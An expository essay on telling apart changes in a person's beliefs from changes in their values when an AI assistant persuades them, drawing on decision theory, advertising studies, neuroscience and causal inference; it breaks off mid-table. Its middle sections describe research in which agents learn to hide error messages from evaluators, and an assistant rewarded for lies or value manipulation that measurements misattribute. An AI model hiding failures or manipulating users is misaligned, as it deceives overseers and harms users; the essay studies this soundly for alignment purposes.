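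The assistant gets full credit for the sale if the message raised the belief to 0.2, and none if it changed only the values. The data are the same in both cases, and they don't even show whether the person now thinks a flood is more or less likely than before. If the designer instead treats beliefs as delicate and values as robust, the scores reverse, to 0 if the belief rose and 1 if the values changed. Treating both as delicate gives 0 in every row, even if the message was an accurate warning.

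A randomised experiment on messages does not help either, because all it measures is the size of the change in betting. Before the message, the person wanted at least 9 units in a flood for each unit they risked. Afterwards, they wanted only 4. Their terms improved by a factor of 9/4 = 2.25, and this factor is the product of two others:

2.25 = (change in the odds of a flood) × (change in the relative worth of money in a flood).

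The designer observes the 2.25 and needs to know how to split it. Each further message only adds another total to split.

With the problem written this way, the designer need not know what money was worth to the person at the start, only how much the message changed it. The policy offers 5 units for each unit risked, so the person would buy it without any change in values if the new belief alone lowered their terms from 9 to below 5, a factor of more than 1.8. The message changed the terms by a factor of 2.25 in total, and 2.25 / 1.8 = 1.25, so the assistant deserves the credit if the message raised the relative worth of money in a flood by less than 25%. A designer may have good reason to think that a dry table of river levels stays within that limit. For a story about a ruined family, the designer would have to guess, and could not use the person's bets to correct the guess.

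### The assumption that hides the problem

Economists usually avoid this problem when they infer beliefs from bets, because they assume state-independent utility, meaning that the same payoff is worth the same in every state. Under this assumption, only one belief fits a person's choices. In the flood example, that belief is 0.2, and the assistant gets its reward.

This convenience is dangerous for a path-specific objective because it attributes the whole factor of 2.25 to belief, and would do so even for a message that worked entirely by making the person dread being poor after a flood. An assistant trained on such scores could keep being rewarded for changing what money is worth to people in different states, even though the designer had declared values off limits.

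The size of the error depends on how far the assumption is from the truth. Tsakas discusses a woman whose husband is paralysed by an illness and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she might value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If she values it twice as much in that case, the same indifference implies a chance of about 82%.

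State-independent utility is a reasonable assumption when the person has no stake in which state occurs. Someone betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn probably cares about the colour only because of the money. The philosopher Frank Ramsey called such events ethically neutral. Tsakas lists many areas where economists study beliefs but the assumption is doubtful, including insurance, medicine, court judgments, house buying, elections and people's opinions of their own abilities. People ask AI assistants about most of these, largely because they have something at stake.

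Choices can sometimes reveal that the assumption of state-independent utility is false. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through several versions of a case that Aumann put to Savage. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he believes each outcome has a probability of one half. Suppose that x units of money would be worth x to him if she lived, but only √x if she died, because he would become cautious. If the prize is 100 units, he would rather bet on some event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × √100 = 5). If the prize is 9 units, he prefers to bet on her death (0.5 × √9 = 1.5, against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9). With state-independent utility, he would bet on whichever event he thought more likely, whatever the prize, so the reversal shows that the assumption is false.

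Suppose instead that if his wife died, he would enjoy everything half as much. The size of the prize then makes no difference to which event he bets on. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and Savage's method assigns him a belief of 2/3 that the operation will succeed, although he thinks the chances are even. If nothing at all would matter to him after her death, the method implies that he thinks her death impossible. As Baccelli puts it, the axioms guarantee that the utilities can always be rescaled to be state-independent, but not that doing so is legitimate. The flood example is like the case where the husband enjoys everything half as much, because the worth of each unit changes by a fixed factor in each state, and choices cannot reveal a change of that kind.

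Paying people for accurate probability reports, as economists do with scoring rules, usually does not avoid the problem. Under the quadratic rule, a person who reports a probability r for a flood loses an amount proportional to (1 − r)² if there is a flood and to r² if there is not. Someone who believes 0.2 and values money equally in both states does best by reporting 0.2. Someone who believes 0.1 but values money at 2 in a flood and 8/9 otherwise wants to minimise 0.1 × 2 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × 8/9 × r², and the best report is again 0.2. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) explains that almost all such schemes fail in this way because choosing what to report means choosing from a menu of bets.

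Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reports that some decision theorists thought none of this mattered, because they saw state-independent utility as a convenient normalisation. The probabilities it yields may differ from what the person really believes, but every way of splitting the products predicts the same choices. That is correct for an insurer who only wants to know how many policies will sell. Tsakas answers that people often want to know someone's beliefs for other reasons. An investor deciding what to buy may want to know what a property expert thinks will happen to house prices, without caring what the expert will buy.

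A path-specific objective also needs more than predictions of choice, because its score depends on a nested counterfactual, which is what the person would do with their new beliefs and their old values. The different ways of splitting the products imply the same behavior before and after the message, but different behavior for this combination of new beliefs and old values.

The problem doesn't depend on people being perfectly rational either. Baccelli notes that it also affects most theories designed to accommodate well-known departures from expected utility, because they keep the relevant axioms. Tsakas mentions that some rival theories escape it, so a designer who could show that people follow one of these would be in a better position.

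### Inferring values from evaluators' feedback

People's evaluations of an AI system also depend on both their beliefs and their values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of responses, and a program infers how much they value each one. The usual method assumes that evaluators see everything the system did. If they do, and if the probability that they prefer one course of events to another is a known function of the difference in value, enough comparisons determine the value of every course of events, up to an additive constant that doesn't affect what the system should do.

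*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when evaluators see only part of an agent's behavior. In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator reads a log from which the agent can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second piece, the agent may not have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. If evaluators consider hiding unlikely enough, they prefer this log to one with an error message, and ordinary training teaches the agent to hide its failures.

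The remedy they study is to model the evaluator's belief explicitly. The score that an evaluator gives to an observation o is then

Σ (probability, in the evaluator's view, that h happened given o) × (value of h),

summed over everything that might have happened. This is expected utility again, with possible histories in place of floods. Lang and colleagues prove that if this belief model is known and correct, the comparisons determine the evaluator's values up to a constant and a remainder that they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of all the changes one could make to the values that would average out to zero, under the evaluator's belief, for every observation. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages along the way. Feedback therefore fixes only the average value of the two, and is compatible with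 an evaluator who loves suppressed messages.

Lang and colleagues ran tests with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training failed to find the best behaviour in all four test settings. Training that took those beliefs into account found it in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) acknowledge that nobody has beliefs about every detail of what a computer did, so they describe evaluators as thinking in terms of features. Their human belief model specifies which features a person cares about, how strongly each feature is really present in a course of events, how strongly the person believes it to be present given what they observe, and any prior limits on how the person could value the features. The person scores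 an observation by multiplying the believed strength of each feature by its value to them, then adding the results.

In their example, a child called Alice rates four stories. She gives −3 to a story with one unit of rule-breaking and one of moral lessons, and 1 to a story with one unit of non-linear storytelling and one of moral lessons. She gives 0 to a story with one unit of scariness and one of moral lessons, and 4 to a story with three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons. These ratings give four equations with four unknowns, and the only solution is that Alice values rule-breaking at −2, non-linear storytelling at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1. When the belief model is given, a few ratings can therefore be enough to work out a person's values exactly.

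An evaluator's false beliefs need not prevent a system from learning their values. Suppose an evaluator of computer code overlooks a security flaw in the only flawed program they see. Their feedback then doesn't show how they value flaws, and a system could conclude that they like flaws. Lang and Forré show that adding one program in which the evaluator notices a flaw is enough to recover the right value, even though the evaluator still misjudges the other program. This depends on the designer knowing which flaws the evaluator noticed.

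### When the belief model is unknown

In practice, the designer has to infer or guess what evaluators believe, and the flood problem returns. Here are two invented evaluators of the installation logs:

| | Trusting evaluator | Suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that a clean log hides a failure | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of a hidden failure | −10 | −2 |
| Value of a visible failure | −3 | −3 |
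| Value of not trying | 0 | 0 |
| Score for a clean log | −1 | −1 |
| Score for a log with an error message | −3 | −3 |
| Score for a log that shows the agent did not try | 0 | 0 |
| What the agent should do after a failure | show the error | hide the error |

The trusting evaluator thinks hidden failures are rare but terrible, while the suspicious one thinks they are common but not so bad. Both evaluators give the same score to any given log. If the designer assumes the suspicious evaluator's belief when the real evaluators are trusting, the agent will learn to hide its failures from people who think hiding them is the worst thing it could do.

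Lang and colleagues prove that if the belief model leaves no ambiguity, a small enough error in it causes only a small error in the inferred values. But how small the error must be depends on the case. In the example, the inferred value of a hidden failure is −1 divided by the assumed belief. If the true belief is 0.1 and the designer assumes 0.11, they infer −9.1 instead of −10. If the true belief is 0.01 and they assume 0.02, which is also 0.01 too high, they infer −50 instead of −100. Values are therefore hardest to recover for events that evaluators think very unlikely, such as skilful deception.

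Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot determine both an agent's values and its way of choosing without further assumptions, so learning both together for the evaluators does not solve the problem.

Lang and Forré propose a weaker requirement than knowing the true belief model. A substitute model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. If the substitute also leaves no ambiguity, the designer can use it to recover the right values without learning the true model. They suggest building the substitute from a large neural network, which would supply the features. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, the designer might instruct the network to consider the material as a typical human evaluator would, or use an earlier, less capable version of the network that would overlook the same things as the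 evaluator. They call constructing this representation their "most precarious assumption". A network that imitates people's answers may not represent their beliefs internally. They have not yet tested the proposal.

Lang and Forré prove that a substitute has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, so a designer who makes the substitute broader to be safe may be able to infer less from it. The two evaluators give the same feedback but have different values, so any substitute that covers both must leave it ambiguous which values produced that feedback. A designer who does not already know whether evaluators are trusting or suspicious therefore cannot find out by choosing a more flexible model.

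Using such a model to detect changes in a person adds another difficulty. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator's values are fixed, which is sensible if the aim is to learn those values once. Suppose the trusting evaluator reads about agents that hide errors, and their belief that a clean log conceals a failure rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Their score for a clean log drops from −1 to −5, although their values haven't changed. A designer who still models the belief as 0.1 will infer that the value of a hidden failure has fallen from −10 to −50. If the belief model is fixed, every change in feedback looks like a change in values, just as assuming state-independent utility makes every change in betting look like a change in beliefs. Two teams applying these standard methods to the same person could therefore disagree about whether an AI had changed the person's values or their beliefs.

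### Comparing whole sequences of events

Some researchers infer values and beliefs together from longer stretches of behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that watches an agent move around a simple grid and uses Bayesian inference to work out its preferences, its possibly false beliefs, and its tendency to give in to temptation. The program's conclusions resembled those of people who saw the same behaviour. But a few actions often fitted several sets of preferences, and more actions help only if the competing explanations predict different actions. Any given choice is equally likely under both explanations of the flood policy, so someone who starts out thinking the explanations equally likely will, by Bayes' rule, still think so however many choices they observe.

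*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a more optimistic result, showing that certain choices reveal a person's goals even if the person has false beliefs. The person compares short sequences of events, such as two clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Moving left leads the robot into a dead end, but a person who believes that the grid wraps around will expect a robot leaving on the left to reappear on the right, near the treasure, and will prefer the clip in which it moves left. An existing method assumes that the person knows how the grid works, so it infers that they want the robot to be on the left. If a chatbot had just convinced the person that the grid wraps around, this method would report a change of goal when only a belief had changed.

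Marklund and Van Roy instead model the person's score for a clip as

(reward for each step shown) + V(final state),

where V is how well the person expects things to go from there. False beliefs affect V but not the rewards. Under two axioms, they prove that any rewards and V that fit all of the person's comparisons include rewards that correctly express the person's goals. In the grid example, the method explains the preference for moving left by a high V at the left edge and leaves the goal where it was.

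The method works because two clips that end in the same state have the same V, so a comparison between them depends only on the rewards along the way. In the flood example, the person could likewise be asked to compare two sequences, each with one flooded year and one dry year, that end in the same circumstances. One sequence gives them an extra unit of money in the flooded year, and the other gives it in the dry year. No probabilities are involved, so their preference shows in which year money is worth more to them. If they were indifferent before the assistant's message but afterwards needed 2.25 units in the dry year to make up for losing one in the flooded year, the message changed their values and left their belief unchanged.

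The axioms limit where this applies, because they require that rewards add up over time and that the person believes nothing in a clip permanently affects how the future unfolds. The second condition is a strong one for someone who might lose their house. The data must also compare two fully described sequences of events, which a purchase, a click or a thumbs-up does not do. Some of these comparisons can only be hypothetical, since nobody can really choose between a past that contained a flood and one that did not. Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the identification problem has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices in some such way. How far beyond is still in dispute. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) rejects the common view that a solution is possible only where people can influence which state occurs.

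## What further evidence could separate values from beliefs?

The designer will not learn from further bets on floods how much of the 2.25-fold change in the person's betting came from belief and how much from value. Economists and neuroscientists have tried several other kinds of evidence, but each requires an extra assumption, and an AI that has been influencing the person can make that assumption false.

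### Asking people what they believe

The designer could simply ask the person how likely a flood is. People may answer carelessly, or cite a high risk to justify a purchase they made for other reasons, so economists often pay for accuracy. But such payments are themselves bets, and Tsakas works out how far a stake in the event distorts the answer under the quadratic scoring rule, for someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk:

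reported odds = true odds × (worth of money if the event happens / worth of money if it does not).

A person can dread a flood and still report honestly, because the dread is the same whatever they report. The distortion arises only if the value they place on extra money depends on whether it floods.

The direction of the error can be hard to guess, as it is in elections. Supporters of a presidential candidate tend to give that candidate better chances than opponents do, and researchers usually attribute this to wishful thinking. Tsakas suggests that some of it may come from the payments. After a defeat, partisans might move abroad, where their money would buy less, and by the formula this would make them overstate their candidate's chances. They might instead console themselves by spending, which would make them understate those chances.

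Tsakas describes two older remedies. In 1999, Edi Karni proposed making the payments very large. If there is a limit to how much money can matter to a person in each state, their answers approach their true beliefs as the payments grow, but the method requires an enormous budget or imaginary money. In 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind suggested that researchers stipulate the probabilities and ask people which bets they would then take.

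Asking the person to assume that a flood has a probability of one half would separate the two explanations of the flood policy. Someone who values money equally in both states would want at least 1 unit in a flood for each unit they risk, while someone who values it 2.25 times as much in a flood would accept as little as 0.44. But the person has to set aside their own estimate of the probability, which may be difficult after a message that made a flood seem imminent. If that estimate still affects their answer, its effect will be mistaken for a difference in values.

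### Betting on something the person has no stake in

Tsakas proposes asking about a second event, which he calls a proxy, and working back from the answers to the belief. His example is the woman whose husband is paralysed. Her insurance choices imply a 90% chance of recovery if money is worth the same to her either way. The procedure goes as follows:

1. The husband enters a trial of a new drug. His wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo, but not which he got.
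2. A researcher asks how likely it is that he got the drug if he turns out to recover, and how likely if he turns out to remain paralysed. She answers 80% and 40%. The researcher pays her for accuracy on whichever question turns out to apply.
3. Weighted by her probabilities of recovery and paralysis, the two answers must average 50%. Only one pair of weights works: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. Within the trial, she therefore gives recovery a probability of 25%.
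4. The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 20% = 5%. Since the placebo itself has a probability of 50%, she gives him a 10% chance of recovering on it. This is also what she would believe if there were no trial.

The payments no longer distort her answers, because each question concerns only one state of her husband's health. If money is worth more to her when he recovers, that raises the value of every possible answer to the first question by the same factor, so her best answer stays the same.

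Once the researcher knows her belief, her insurance choices reveal her values. She acts as though the odds of recovery were 9 to 1 but believes they are 1 to 9, so money must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. The numbers are invented, but with them a scoring rule would have led her to report 90% when she believed 10%.

The method depends on four conditions:

1. Once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she does not care whether he took the drug.
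2. Some outcome of the trial, here the placebo, leaves her belief where it would have been without the trial.
3. She accepts that the chance of getting the drug is 50%.
4. She thinks the drug affects his chance of recovery.

Her choices can test only the fourth condition, and only if the first is true. Tsakas acknowledges this and compares the method to instrumental variables in econometrics, where researchers replace a doubtful assumption about the variable of interest with a more defensible one about a variable chosen for the purpose. A researcher who doubts the placebo can instead use a gene that half of all men carry and that is known to be linked with recovery. If no suitable event exists, the researcher can create one with an urn containing coloured balls that stand for experts' predictions and other balls that mean nothing.

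A forecast could play this role in the flood example. Suppose half of all forecasts of a flood come from hydrologists and half from coin tosses, and the person knows this. They see one such forecast and say how likely it is that a hydrologist made it if a flood follows, and how likely if no flood follows. The table is for a person who thinks hydrologists are 16 times as likely to forecast a flood when one is coming as when one is not.

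| | The message raised the belief | The message changed the values |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a flood | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Worth of money in a flood, relative to otherwise | 1 | 2.25 |
| Report under the quadratic scoring rule | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the forecast is a hydrologist's, if a flood follows | 80% | 86% |
| Chance that the forecast is a hydrologist's, if none follows | 20% | 29% |

The bets and the scoring rule give the same result in both columns, while the two new answers differ. The designer does not need to know how much the person trusts hydrologists, because the answers determine that too.

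The differences are small, so the method needs careful answers. If the wife had said 45% instead of 40% to the second question, the researcher would have inferred a belief of about 6% instead of 10%. Tsakas presents a theorem and worked examples, not an experiment, and lists practical difficulties: people may update their beliefs incorrectly, be unsure what they believe, misunderstand the payments, or struggle to reason about conditions that have not occurred. An earlier version of the paper says researchers could correct for faulty updating by collecting extra data on how people respond to evidence. But if the AI has changed how its users respond to evidence, corrections estimated before that change will be wrong.

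The third condition is the most vulnerable to an AI. Suppose the message changed only the person's values, but earlier conversations with the assistant made them slightly suspicious of official announcements. They think that only 40% of flood forecasts come from hydrologists, rather than the announced 50%. Their answers become 81% and 21%, from which the designer infers a belief of about 0.18 instead of 0.1. If the person still valued money as they did before the message, a belief of 0.18 would be high enough to make the policy attractive. The assistant therefore scores 1 for the sale when it should have scored 0, even though the person answered both questions honestly and misjudged the announced figure by only ten percentage points.

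An AI could also break the first condition by giving the person a stake in who was right. A user who has defended the assistant's forecasts to their family may care whether a forecast came from the assistant even after seeing whether the river rose.

### Watching choices as information arrives

Giving a person one piece of information changes their beliefs but doesn't separate those beliefs from their values, even if the designer knows exactly how informative it is. Suppose a river gauge gives a high reading before 90% of floods and on 10% of other occasions. By Bayes' rule, a high reading multiplies the person's odds of a flood by 9. If they would previously bet on a flood only if it paid at least 4 units for each unit risked, they will now accept 4/9 of a unit. They would make the same bets whether their initial belief was 0.2 and money was worth the same to them in a flood, or their initial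 belief was 0.1 and money was worth 2.25 times as much in a flood. Their bets depend on the odds of a flood multiplied by the relative value of money in a flood, and this product is 1/4 before the reading and 9/4 after it in both cases.

The frequency of high gauge readings provides new evidence. Suppose the person manages houses on many similar rivers and checks a gauge before betting on each.

| | Belief 0.2, money worth the same | Belief 0.1, money worth 2.25 times as much in a flood |
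|---|---|---|
| Lowest payout accepted without a gauge | 4 | 4 |
| Lowest payout accepted after a high reading | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Lowest payout accepted after a low reading | 36 | 36 |
| Share of readings the person should expect to be high | 26% | 18% |

The last row adds the high readings before floods to those on other occasions: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%, or 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The designer can measure this rate without seeing the gauges by counting how often the manager takes a bet that can win 1 unit for each unit risked, because the manager will take it after every high reading and never after a low one.

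Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proves that data of this kind can determine both beliefs and state-dependent utilities. If the researcher knows how informative the signal is, one set of choices is enough. Otherwise, they need choices under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other.

The second result relies on the principle that a rational person should not expect new information to change their belief on average. If they expected their belief to rise on average, they should have raised it already. Suppose the manager takes the even bet 18% of the time. If money were worth the same in both states, their bets would imply a probability of 0.2 without a gauge, 0.69 after a high reading and 0.03 after a low one. But 0.18 × 0.69 + 0.82 × 0.03 is about 0.15, not 0.2, so money cannot be worth the same in both states. The average after a reading equals the probability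 without a gauge only if money is worth 2.25 times as much in a flood, in which case the probabilities become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.012, and 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.012 is about 0.1.

UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes how researchers could use this to study discrimination. A manager may turn down minority applicants because he thinks they are unqualified or because he doesn't want to work with them. If his firm introduces a test of job skills, his hiring should follow applicants' true quality more closely. How his hiring changes depends on why he turned applicants down before, because the test changes his beliefs about applicants but not whom he likes. Better diagnostic equipment could similarly help show whether a doctor prescribes a drug because it works or because the manufacturer pays.

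Tsakas notes that Lu's method needs many independent decisions, so it can't be applied to one-off events such as the husband's recovery. A platform with millions of users has many decisions to observe, but pooling them would assume that users share the same beliefs and values.

Deception is a more serious problem for the method, which uses the frequency of the observed choices to measure how often the person expected each signal. This is reasonable for an experienced manager. But suppose only 10% of the rivers will flood, and an assistant has convinced the manager that 20% will. The manager's values have not changed, so they bet as in the first column of the table, but high readings arrive 18% of the time, as in the second. The method then estimates their belief as 0.1 and infers that they care more about money in a flood, so a lie that changed only their beliefs looks like a change in values.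 A designer who treated only values as delicate would withhold reward for the wrong reason, and one who treated only beliefs as delicate would reward the lie.

The information used as the treatment must also come from a source other than the assistant, because the designer is trying to find out whether the assistant's own messages affect only beliefs. Watching people decide how much to read doesn't help much either. In *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2022) prove that knowing what information costs someone puts no testable limits on their choices unless the researcher also restricts the utilities that their actions can have in each state.

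*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) shows how choices can separate information from a different kind of motive, the fear of blame. It models a doctor who decides which treatments to make available, receives a diagnostic report, and then picks one. She may leave out an experimental treatment because she expects the report to reveal little about who would benefit, or because colleagues might later ask why she had not used it. In one example, adding the treatment raises the expected benefit to patients from 6 to 6.5, but a doctor who cares enough about such scrutiny still leaves it out. Her list alone does not reveal how much information she expects or how much she fears blame, but the list and how often she picks each treatment together reveal both. In the model, fear of blame affects only which treatments she lists, so her choices from the list reveal her information, and the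 list then reveals the fear. The counterpart for an AI would be a message that changed which options people wanted to have but could not affect what they chose from them, which is a demanding condition for a persuasive message.

### New buyers and experienced buyers

Economists who study advertising have long faced the designer's problem, since an advertisement may tell people about a product or make them like it for its image. *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising* (Ackerberg, 2001) separates these effects by comparing shoppers who have never tried a yogurt with shoppers who have. Prestige should influence both groups. Experienced shoppers already know what the yogurt is like, so if the advertisement still makes them buy more, it must be working in some way other than informing them.

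Ackerberg applied this to Yoplait 150, a newly launched yogurt that nobody had tried at the start. The details here come from seminar slides on the study by Adamopoulos (2011). The data covered about 2,000 households in two markets from 1986 to 1988, including their purchases, weekly prices and the television commercials they saw. In a model of whether a household bought the yogurt on a given shopping trip, the effect of advertising was 2.04 (standard error 0.72) for people new to the brand and 0.90 (standard error 0.64) for experienced buyers. On Ackerberg's argument, 0.90 is the prestige effect, and the difference of 1.14 is the effect of information. For the average new buyer, an extra 30-second commercial each week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut.

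Ackerberg concludes that the advertisements worked mainly by informing people. *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets* (Ackerberg, 2003) models how shoppers learn from both advertisements and experience, and reaches the same conclusion. But the 2001 estimates are too imprecise to clearly distinguish the effect on experienced buyers from either zero or 2.04. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is about 1.2 standard errors. Allowing households to differ in how much they like the brand raises the difference to 1.87 but makes the prestige effect even less certain, at 0.43 with a standard error of 1.21.

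The comparison also assumes that image matters equally to both groups. Someone who has never tasted a yogurt may be more impressed by its image than someone who eats it every week, and the method would then count some of the effect of image as an effect of information. Experienced buyers are also a selected group, because people who like yogurt are more likely to have tried a new one.

A designer could adapt the idea by sending the flood message to hydrologists who already know how often the river has flooded. Suppose their betting terms improve by a factor of 1.5, compared with 2.25 for the public. If the message affects the two groups' values equally, belief accounts for a factor of 2.25 / 1.5 = 1.5 among the public. That is less than the 1.8 needed to sell the policy through belief alone, so the assistant should get no credit.

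This assumption is unlikely to hold for an assistant that adapts to each user. It might give hydrologists figures and tell everyone else a story about a ruined family, and the hydrologists' response would then be weak evidence of the story's effect on others. The designer could solve that problem by showing both groups the same recorded message, but this would not make a hydrologist and a frightened homeowner equally responsive to the story. The designer also needs experts on every subject the assistant gives advice about, and many questions, such as whether someone was right in a quarrel with a friend, have no experts.

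### Different beliefs and costs with the same best response

In a laboratory, neuroscientists can control both how often events occur and how heavily mistakes are penalized. They use this control to test whether people track the two separately. In *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012) asked people to reproduce time intervals drawn from several distributions, some uniform, some skewed and some with two peaks. They also varied how feedback depended on the size of the error.

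Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) designed a more direct test in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*. In vision science, metamers are colours that look the same but consist of different wavelengths. Sohn and Jazayeri use the word for two combinations of a prior (how often each event occurs) and a cost (how much each error matters) that make the same behaviour optimal. The two explanations of the flood policy are metamers in this sense.

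The experiment switches people from one combination of prior and cost to its metamer, a different combination for which the same responses are best. Someone who has only learned by trial and error which responses work has no reason to change. Someone who has learned the prior and the cost separately must relearn both, and their responses may shift while they do. People's sensitivity to the switch therefore shows whether they have separate internal models, even though their settled behaviour would be the same either way.

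Sohn and Jazayeri ran two experiments on tasks that researchers had previously explained with Bayesian theory. The results supported separate models of prior and cost in an interval-timing task, but not in a visuomotor rotation task, where people have to adjust their hand movements because the visual feedback is rotated. Even if a Bayesian model describes someone's behaviour well, that is not enough to show they have a belief and a cost in mind. If some clicks are more like the rotation task, a message could change those clicks without changing a belief or a cost.

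The method shows whether a person keeps the two quantities apart, but the designer needs to know which of them a particular message changed. The method also depends on the experimenter setting both the prior and the cost. Nobody sets how much a flood matters to a homeowner, and an assistant that can influence this takes away the experimenter's control.

### Confidence and brain activity

If people's choices reflect both beliefs and values, a researcher might look for another sign of belief, such as how confident people feel. An ideal observer's confidence would depend on both how clear the evidence is and what they already knew. *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a noisy image was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from 45 degrees. The experiment was designed to distinguish between ways people might work out how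 confident to be, and their confidence did not seem to depend on what they already knew. A message about how often a river floods changes this kind of prior knowledge. Judging an image is very different from assessing a flood risk, but the result is a reason not to treat a confidence rating as a direct measurement of belief.

Interpreting recordings of brain activity still requires assumptions. *Metamers and Mixtures* (Haefner, 2025) explains that testing a Bayesian model on neural data normally takes two hypotheses, one about which hidden variable a group of neurons represents and another about how their activity represents a belief about it. If the test fails, either could be wrong. Haefner and two colleagues propose a way to test the first without the second. They look for two different images that should leave an ideal observer with the same belief, then check whether the neurons respond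 to both the same way. If they don't, the hypothesis about the hidden variable is false, however the brain represents beliefs.

A similar test for persuasion would use two messages that leave a person with the same belief about floods, one of them more emotional. If brain activity differed, the emotional message must have changed something besides that belief. But a researcher would first need to know that both messages produce the same belief. For images, a model of vision can supply such pairs, and Haefner illustrates the method with a model of how people perceive motion. No comparable model exists for a story about a family who lost their house. The difference in brain activity might also reflect the wording, or brief sadness that didn't lastingly change what the person wanted.

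### Changing only one side

These methods can separate belief from value when the researcher knows that something affects only one of them. A gauge reading changes what the manager believes but not what money is worth to them. A stipulated probability fixes the belief, so any remaining difference comes from value. In the drug trial, the wife's stake is the same whether her husband took the drug or the placebo, so it doesn't affect her answers. Ackerberg's method requires a slightly weaker assumption, because prestige may influence both groups of shoppers as long as it influences them equally.

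People's choices alone cannot show that something affects only their values or only their beliefs. Someone has to know this beforehand, as a researcher does when a coin flip decides who gets a drug, or judge it plausible, as with a test of job skills. That judgement is harder to defend if people tend to believe what they want to be true. Tsakas cites research in which people overestimated their own abilities and the chances of political events they favoured. If people do tend to think this way, an assistant that makes someone want an outcome more may also make them think it more likely, and the designer has to decide whether to count the change in belief as part of the change in value.

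These methods are therefore most useful where the AI has least influence. A designer could use them to study a fixed set of messages, with gauges or forecasts that the AI doesn't control and participants who have no history with it. The results might show that plain tables of river levels change beliefs but barely affect values. Applying the methods to an assistant in training is riskier. If the assistant is rewarded for sales that the method attributes to belief, its reward will rise whenever its users' trust in the forecasts shifts in a way that makes a change of value look like a change of belief.

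## Is "human preference" a well-defined causal variable?

Evidence that separates values from beliefs helps the designer only if a person's values form a variable that the objective can hold at a definite level, with a definite result. Some variables, such as total cholesterol, fail this condition even though people can measure them and put them in a causal graph.

### Setting a total

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use a simplified model with two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. A doctor who measures only the total sees three levels: low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if just one is high. The table gives the risk of heart disease in two versions of the model.

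| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk if the mixture matters | Risk if only the total matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% | 10% |
| high | low | medium | 10% | 30% |
| low | high | medium | 80% | 30% |
| high | high | high | 30% | 80% |

Suppose the doctor wants to know what a patient's risk would be if their total cholesterol were medium. If the mixture matters, the risk is 10% with a drug that leaves HDL high and LDL low, and 80% with a drug that does the reverse. The average risk in the model's population is about 48%, so bringing the total to medium could help or harm the patient. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial would not expose the problem, because it would measure the risk only with the drug the researchers happened to use. Another drug with the same effect on the total could have the opposite effect on risk, and the researchers could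 not tell this from their results.

If only the total matters, both drugs lead to a risk of 30%, so the manipulation has a determinate effect on heart disease. It may still have no determinate effect on an illness that depends on HDL alone. Dong therefore argues in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well defined or ill defined only relative to a particular effect. Total cholesterol could be a poor variable for studying heart disease but a good one for studying something else.

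Data can sometimes reveal which case applies. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, an illness affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. If the mixture of HDL and LDL matters, their numbers imply that among people with medium total cholesterol, about 36% of those with the illness get heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it, because the illness is a sign of high HDL. If only the total matters, the rate is 30% in both groups, and an algorithm can estimate the total's effect even if it allows for ambiguous manipulations. Spirtes and Scheines have to relax faithfulness slightly to permit this, since the independence between the illness and heart disease, given the total, comes from the particular numbers and not from the arrows in the causal graph.

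### Wanting a vaccine

Much of what people want resembles a total. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination only because she doesn't want flu. In general, he proposes that

value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + the difference the person thinks it makes to other things they value.

Say that having flu is 100 units worse for Miriam than not having it, and that she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 40% to 25%. Vaccination is then worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 to her. An assistant could halve this figure by persuading her that flu is half as bad as she thought, or that the vaccine is half as effective. The table also shows whether she would wear a mask that she thinks lowers her risk by 10 percentage points but causes her 7 units of discomfort.

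| | Before | Flu seems half as bad | Vaccine seems half as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad flu is | 100 | 50 | 100 |
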